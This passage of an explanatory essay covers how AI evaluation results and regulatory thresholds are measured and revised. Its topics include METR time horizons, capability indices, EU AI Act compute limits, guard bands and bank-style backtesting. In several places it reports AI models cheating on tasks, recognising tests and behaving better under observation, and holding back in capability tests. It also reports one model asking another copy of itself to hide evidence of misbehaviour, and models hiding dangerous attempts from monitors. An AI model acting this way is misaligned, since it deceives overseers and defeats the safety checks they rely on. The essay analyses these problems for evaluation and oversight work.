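Undetected cheating can also lead to revisions. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. If they later find a case they missed, a pass becomes a failure. This will usually shorten the horizon, but a new failure on a very easy task could lengthen it, for the same reason that extra successes shortened the horizon of Opus 4.6.

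### Longer and less well-defined tasks

METR's tracker has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a broader assessment whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

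Longer tasks address the curve's main weakness, which was that little data constrained it beyond 30 hours. But paying people to spend weeks on a task is expensive, so the lengths assigned to such tasks are likely to depend more on guesses.

The open-ended tasks change what METR is measuring. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. An automatic check cannot determine whether a test design is useful, so this result depends on the staff's judgement, and other judges might revise it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had earlier found that models do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it. A lower horizon on open-ended tasks would therefore not mean that the earlier horizons were too high for the tasks they covered.

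### Indices that re-estimate old scores

METR fits each model's curve separately, so the results of a new model cannot change an old model's horizon. Indices that combine many benchmarks often lack this protection. They commonly use item-response theory, which estimates the ability C of each model and the difficulty D of each benchmark together. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

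where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose an old model took only one benchmark and scored 50%. Its estimated ability then equals the benchmark's estimated difficulty, say 140. Later, several new models do well on other benchmarks but unexpectedly badly on this one. The index raises the benchmark's difficulty to 143, and the old model's ability rises to 143 as well, although nobody has tested it again. A model with results on many benchmarks would move less.

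The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI. Anthropic keeps its own version, which METR used in November 2026 to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

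An earlier estimate was about 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi attributes the rise to the inclusion of models that Anthropic had not released. He notes that, with only the public models, one could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress.

Some of the change from 1.7 to 1.9 may reflect faster progress rather than a revision, because three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026 and so also extended the period that the estimate covers. The same caution applies to a comparison in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models were not yet speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR later estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, with a range of 1.3 to 3, but that estimate describes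 October and includes causes other than AI, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong in August. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic was wrong, because it removed from the public report most of the reasoning on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

### Behaviour that changes under observation

Rates of harmful or deceptive behaviour depend on graders and test conditions too. Anthropic first reported a rate of harmful answers of 0.83% for Claude Opus 4.8, then 1.21% after updating its evaluations. If the questions stayed the same and neither grader flagged harmless answers, the old grader caught about 69% as many harmful answers as the new one. If the questions also changed, the two rates may not measure the same quantity.

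The cheating rate that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol also measures behaviour, and METR believes that such rates depend partly on how the instructions are worded. A developer could therefore lower the measured rate by rewriting the prompts. The effect on cheating in ordinary use would depend on whether users write similar prompts.

A harder problem arises when a model recognises that someone is testing it. Let d be its rate of harmful answers in ordinary use, r the share of test questions it recognises as a test, and d′ its rate on those questions. If the test questions otherwise resemble ordinary use, the measured rate is

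$$m=(1-r)d+rd'.$$

Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 1.4%, and the model recognises 43% of the test questions and never answers those harmfully. The measured rate is then 0.8%. These are the same two rates as in the release example, but here the grader has made no mistake, so regrading the stored answers would not reveal the error. Repeating the test would not help either if the model recognises the same questions again. The developer would have to make the questions look more like ordinary use, or sample ordinary use directly.

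Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. A model that treats an artificial scenario as fiction might give a harmful answer that it would refuse to give a real user. In that case, a more realistic test would lower the rate of harmful answers. In tests of ability, a model that recognizes the test could hold back or use what it knows about the test to cheat.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that its monitoring would detect worse. If future models misbehave much less in tests, METR could become more concerned, because the models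 might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the measured rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean either that the model has improved or that the measurement has got worse.

### Causes and directions

In four of these cases, someone later replaced a published figure. The three values for GPT-5.6 Sol do not count because METR published them together, and neither do METR's alternative calculations for Opus 4.6.

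| Case | Main cause | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's new task suite (January 2026) | Redefined quantity, with some corrected tasks | GPT-4 down, newer models up |
| METR's corrected curve (March 2026) | Corrected method | 50% horizons of strong models down, of weak models up |
| Harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 | New grader and possibly new questions | Up |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | New data, some of it from later months | Up |

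Four cases are too few to show whether revisions generally raise or lower estimates. Two of them, both from one organisation, moved the estimates for different models in opposite directions. The sample is also unlikely to be representative, because people are more likely to recheck a figure that surprises them. METR, for example, concentrated on Opus 4.6 because it had the longest horizon and was the most sensitive to the method. If analysts mostly recheck record scores, the revisions they publish will tend to be downward even if errors across all models are equally likely to be too high or too low.

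Narrower predictions are safer when they follow from how a measurement works. A flatter curve lengthens the horizon of a model near the top of the suite and shortens that of a model near the bottom. A grader that catches more violations without flagging more harmless answers raises the measured rate of harm. If cheating counts as failure, discovering that a model cheated on long tasks shortens its horizon. But the next revision may correct several errors at once, so knowing the direction of one error is not enough to predict the direction of the revision.

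## Safety limits and legal thresholds set on estimates

Regulators have to decide which models need extra safeguards before anyone knows how the estimates will next be revised. The EU's AI Act bases its main limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, so its provider (the company that puts it on the EU market) must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

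### Estimating compute before and after training

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the number of operations, C. One starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U,$$

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed and U the share of that speed they achieve. The other starts from the model. For many large language models,

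$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D,$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the limit. The developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and expects to run them for 27 days at 40% of that speed, which gives 9.2 × 10²⁴. If the chips achieve 45% and the developer uses the extra speed to train on more text, the total is 10.4 × 10²⁴, above the limit. U and D are only planned values until training ends, when the developer can read the actual values from its records.

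The result also depends on what counts as training. The Commission asks providers to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models. In the example, using 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to generate private text would raise the planned total from 9.0 × 10²⁴ to 10.2 × 10²⁴. Those operations would not count if the text were publicly accessible.

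Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If a provider reports 9.0 × 10²⁴, the actual compute could be anywhere from 6.3 to 11.7 × 10²⁴. The tolerance does not change the limit of 10²⁵. To be sure of catching every model above it, the Commission would have to require notification from a reported 7.7 × 10²⁴ upwards. Instead, it tells providers below the limit to monitor their actual and expected compute closely during training and for the rest of the model's life.

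### Notification, and what happens if the estimate is wrong

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will. The guidelines call for the estimate before the main training run starts, because companies plan large runs well in advance. The deadline can therefore pass before the model exists. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended three reports: one when the developer commits the computing resources, one after training, and one when the model is final. Regulators would then have a separate estimate from each stage.

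If the estimate starts below the limit and rises during training, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the limit. If it fails to do so, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The provider's duties then run from the moment the model met the condition, even if nobody noticed at the time. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's notice on its *enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they include demanding access to a model, imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and asking a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

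A provider can also accept the compute figure and dispute the conclusion. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. But the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the decision rested on substantially incomplete or incorrect information, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

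### Easier to verify than the risk

An inspector can check a compute figure in several ways. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both formulas and investigating when the results disagree. Cloud companies keep records of their customers' compute use, although regulators may need new legal powers to see them. Inspectors should also look more closely at a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Finding an undeclared training run is harder. Even so, a tolerance of 30% in either direction spans less than a factor of two, while METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 13.

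There are no comparable records for systemic risk. The risk depends on what a model can do, who uses it, and how well society can defend itself, and all three can change after training. Erben and colleagues call the relationship between capability and systemic risk poorly understood.

Critics therefore object that the Act measures the wrong thing, even if it measures it precisely. Under *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute predicts some of this well. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next token. But compute predicts performance on any single task poorly, and a dangerous capability may depend on only a few tasks. Developers can also improve a model considerably with a modest amount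 of later training, or by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

Some risks depend little on capability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* gives the example of a biased model, which becomes a systemic problem when enough people use it.

These weaknesses call for different corrections. As training methods become more efficient, developers can reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the limit. But a regulator can examine only so many models, and society may learn to cope with capabilities that were once alarming, which are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶, to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, growth would offset a tenfold increase in the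 limit in about a year and a half, and a 30% error in the estimate equals only about two months of growth.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher limit, to ease the burden on their own companies. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the limit within months.

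The best defence of the compute limit is that it only selects models for closer examination. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title as the study by Erben and colleagues, argues that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, then choose safeguards based on the results. An error then leads to an unnecessary examination or a missed one. This defence is weaker for the AI Act, because crossing the limit triggers duties before anyone has examined the model. However, the Commission can designate a risky model that is below the limit.

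### Thresholds on capability

Developers' own safety rules refer to capabilities directly. OpenAI assigns its models levels of cyber capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first launch that OpenAI treated as High, which it did as a precaution. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that the model had reached Critical.

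"Cannot rule out" is a statement about probability, and it can be a sensible standard even when the higher level is unlikely. Suppose needless safeguards cost 1 unit and missing a dangerous model costs k units. If the probability that the model has reached the level is p, treating it as dangerous costs 1 − p on average and treating it as safe costs kp. The developer should therefore apply the safeguards when

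$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

If failing to act on a model that has reached the level is 19 times as bad as acting on one that hasn't, the developer should act at any probability above 5%. Most models with a probability of 10% would turn out not to have reached the level, but classifying them as a precaution would still have been right given what was known at the time. A fair review would later check whether about one in ten of these models had reached the level, rather than expect most of the classifications to prove correct.

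Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained twofold speed-up from its models. In August 2026, it judged that they had not reached this threshold. METR later estimated a speed-up of about twofold from all causes, with a range of 1.3 to 3. If causes other than the models, such as more computing power, accounted for a factor of 1.25, the models' contribution would be 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6, below the threshold. The top of the range would give 3 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4, above it. This evidence would count as reaching the threshold under a "cannot rule out" standard, but probably not under a "more likely than not" standard.

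Requiring a speed-up to be "sustained" adds a delay, because one that has lasted a month could be a burst caused by a single new model. If Anthropic decides that six months is long enough, it can confirm the change only after research has been faster for six months. A forecast could trigger safeguards earlier, but would sometimes do so for bursts that fade.

### Who must prove what

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has to show that the model is not among the most advanced or does not present systemic risk. For a model below that limit, the Commission has to make the case for designation. Near the limit, an error of a few percent in the compute estimate can therefore decide who has to produce evidence. The developer knows much more about the model than the regulator does, which is a reason to put the burden on the developer when the evidence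 is unclear.

OpenAI's precautionary rule also places the burden of proof on showing safety, but OpenAI both supplies and judges the evidence. It can set the standard of proof for its own product, and outsiders cannot easily tell how unlikely a risk must be before OpenAI treats it as ruled out.

Evidence for lowering a model's classification is harder to produce than evidence for raising it. One successful attack on a well-defended test system proves that the model can carry out such an attack, but repeated failures may only reflect poor instructions, too little time, or the model holding back. A convincing case for a lower level must therefore include a serious attempt to bring out the capability, for example by giving the model good tools and extra training on the task.

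Safeguards do not lower the classification under either scheme. OpenAI's public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but the model is still at the Critical level. The Commission likewise rejects existing or planned safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk class. This is useful because the capability would remain if the safeguards failed or a thief removed them.

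A model's classification under the AI Act can be lowered because other models improve. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, so an unchanged model can stop meeting the standard. If the Commission designated the model by its own decision, the provider can request a reassessment after six months, giving objective and new reasons. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capability with a set of benchmarks, but the classification would then depend on which benchmarks the Commission chose and how it combined them.

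### Sizing a guard band

When the limit applies to a measured rate, the regulator can decide in advance how much risk of a wrongful approval to accept. In the release example, the limit is 1% and the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. Among models that break the rule, the hardest to catch has a true rate only just above 1%. Its measured rates are spread around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 5% of them fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below. To keep the risk of wrongful approval at 5%, the regulator must set the passing value at

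$$g = 1 - 1.645 \times 0.3 \approx 0.51.$$

The guard band is about half a percentage point wide, so the release with a measured rate of 0.8% would fail. With 880 questions, 0.5% means four harmful answers. An exact calculation is slightly stricter, because a model with a true rate of 1% gives four or fewer harmful answers 6% of the time and three or fewer 2% of the time. A regulator that wants such a model to pass no more than 5% of the time can therefore allow only three.

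The guard band also rejects many compliant models. The table uses the normal approximation with the same standard error for every model. The last column shows the effect of asking four times as many questions, which halves the standard error and raises the passing value to 0.75%.

| True rate | Refused at 1%, no guard band | Refused with guard band | Refused with guard band and four times the questions |
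|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (safe) | 1% | 24% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% (safe) | 5% | 49% | 5% |
| 0.8% (safe) | 25% | 84% | 62% |
| 1.0% (at the limit) | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 1.4% (unsafe) | 91% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the harm from an unsafe release and the value of the safe models refused. More testing improves the trade for models well below the limit, which gives developers a reason to pay for the tests. No practical amount of testing will help a model at 0.99% much, so a developer that wants to be confident of approval has to aim for a rate well under the limit.

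A guard band for sampling error does not account for a grader's mistakes. If the grader misses a third of harmful answers and flags no harmless ones, a true rate of 1% produces a measured rate of 0.67%. To keep the same 5% risk, the regulator could allow at most one flagged answer in 880. If nobody has measured how often the grader is wrong, the regulator cannot calculate how wide the guard band should be.

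A margin can also favour the party being tested, as the EU's quarter-point margin for structural budget balances did. In the release example, a regulator who wanted at most a 5% risk of wrongly refusing a complying model would approve models with measured rates up to about 1.5%. With the same uncertainty, the passing value could therefore be 0.5% or 1.5%, depending on which party bears the burden of proof.

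### Checking forecasts against outcomes

A guard band limits the risk of error if the stated uncertainty is right. Bank supervisors can check such statements by backtesting, which compares past forecasts with outcomes. Each day a bank forecasts its value at risk, the loss it has only a 1% chance of exceeding the next day. Nobody can observe the true value at risk, even afterwards. If the bank forecasts $10 million and loses $3 million, the true figure could have been $5 million or $50 million. But if the forecasts are right, losses should exceed them on about one day in a hundred, however much the value at risk changes from day to day.

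The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, counts these breaches over 250 trading days and sorts the results into zones. The probabilities follow from the binomial distribution, assuming that breaches on different days are independent.

| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Chance if breaches really occur 1% of the time | Chance if they occur 2% of the time |
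|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89% | 44% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3% |

Under the Committee's current standard, the multiplier applied to a bank's capital requirement rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red. A graded penalty is appropriate because the number of breaches is weak evidence of a model's accuracy. A bank with an accurate model will enter the amber zone about one year in nine, while a bank with twice the proper breach rate will stay in the green zone 44% of the time. If the Committee had rejected every model with five breaches, it would have rejected many good ones.

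A test that only counts breaches is also easy to game. A bank could forecast an impossibly large loss on 99 days and a large gain on the hundredth. It would have a breach on about one day in a hundred and pass the test, although its forecasts would be useless. A bank can also pass when all its breaches fall in the same week, even though such clustering suggests that it reacts too slowly to a crisis. Supervisors therefore need to know when the breaches happened as well as how many.

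A developer of language models could use the same method. Before each month, it would publish an upper limit on the number of harmful answers in a random sample of conversations, set so that it estimates a 1% chance of exceeding the limit. Auditors would later count the harmful answers and record any breach. This would test the developer's stated uncertainty, including its allowance for changes in how people use the model. Monthly forecasts would take 250 months to match the number a bank makes in a year, although weekly forecasts or separate forecasts for many products would shorten this. Harmful answers are also harder to measure than a bank's daily loss, which is fairly clear from its accounts, because someone has to judge whether each answer was harmful. If the auditors use the same faulty grader as the developer, forecasts that should fail the test will pass it.

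### Which forecasts a score can rank

To choose between two forecasters, a supervisor needs a score that rewards the better forecast. A quantity is called elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the quantity's true value. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a penalty S, this means

$$T(F)=\arg\min_x E_{Y\sim F}[S(x,Y)],$$

where F is the true distribution of outcomes and T(F) is the quantity in question, with no other forecast doing equally well.

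The mean is elicitable with the penalty (x − y)². A 99% value at risk is elicitable with a penalty of 0.01 for each dollar the loss falls below the forecast and 0.99 for each dollar it rises above. Raising the forecast by a dollar adds 0.01 to the penalty on most days and subtracts 0.99 on breach days. The two effects balance exactly when breaches have a 1% chance. The bank that forecast impossible losses would get a terrible score, because the huge gap between forecast and loss would add to its penalty on 99 days out of 100.

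A rate of harmful answers is a mean, since each answer counts as 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. The squared penalty can therefore rank a forecast of 0.8% against one of 1.4% without anyone knowing the true rate, but it takes many answers to do so reliably. If the true rate is 1.4%, the expected penalties differ by only (0.014 − 0.008)², or 0.000036 per answer, and chance variation is much larger. The 1.4% forecast would need about 4,000 correctly graded answers to have a 95% chance of getting the lower total penalty.

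Value at risk is seriously flawed as a safety measure because it ignores the size of the losses beyond it. A bank that loses $11 million on one day in a hundred can have the same value at risk as one that loses $1 billion just as often. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, distinguishes them. The Basel Committee adopted expected shortfall for calculating capital requirements, using the worst 2.5% of outcomes, but kept value at risk for counting breaches.

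Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring rule always makes the true value the best forecast. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting brought this to wide attention in 2011. A simple example uses the worst half of days. Portfolio A loses $5 million every day, and portfolio B loses $10 million one day in four and nothing otherwise, so both have an expected shortfall of $5 million. If a scoring rule made $5 million the best forecast for each portfolio, it would also make it the best forecast for a bank that tossed a coin each morning to choose between them, because the bank's expected penalty for any forecast would be the average of the two portfolios' penalties. But the bank's worst half of days would include losses of $10 million (an eighth of all days) and $5 million (three eighths), which average $6.25 million. No scoring rule can therefore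 make the true value the best forecast in all three cases.

Expected shortfall can be backtested, although some risk managers concluded that it could not and that regulators should not rely on it. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely replied in 2014 that testing one forecast is a different task from ranking rival forecasts, and they proposed tests that do not need a score for ranking. In 2016 Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved that expected shortfall and value at risk are elicitable as a pair, so a supervisor can rank forecasters who report both. Backtesting is still difficult in practice because a bank has only about six losses in the worst 2.5% over 250 days, and one extreme loss can dominate their average.

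Safety rules for AI systems involve the same choice. A rule on how often answers are harmful uses a mean, while a rule on the average severity of the worst 1% of answers uses an expected shortfall. The second rule captures catastrophic answers better. To rank forecasts of that average, an auditor should also ask each forecaster for the severity at which the worst 1% begins.

### Why rare harms resist checking

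All these checks need failures to count, or enough trials for the absence of failures to be informative. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below p at 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that a model meets a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The stricter limit can be necessary for a widely used model, since a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 10,000 failures in 10 million conversations.

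Safe models often fail this test too. A model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A regulator can make the test fairer to safe models by allowing one failure and requiring about 4,700 trials, but this costs more. The regulator has to fix the number of trials in advance so that the developer cannot gain by choosing when to stop.

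The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 300 requests, each in 10 versions, and the results for any two versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The trials carry about as much information as 545 independent ones, which supports a limit of about 1 in 180. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately. If one phrasing in a million defeats the safeguards, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

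Limits on the risk of catastrophe cannot be backtested directly. Testing a 1% limit on the yearly chance of a disaster would take 250 years of records to match the evidence a bank collects in 250 days, and the first breach could be intolerable.

Testers can sometimes divide a rare failure into more common steps. Suppose harm requires a model to attempt something dangerous and a monitor to miss it. If the model makes no attempt in about 300 trials, testers can estimate that it makes one less than 1% of the time. If the monitor catches all of 300 staged attempts, they can estimate that it misses less than 1% of them. Together, these results support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of harm, with at least 90% confidence. They take about 600 trials, while testing for harm directly would take tens of thousands. But the staged attempts have to resemble the ones the model would really make. If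 the model attempts something dangerous only when it has found a way to hide it, the monitor may miss nearly every real attempt, and the true rate of harm could be close to 1 in 100.
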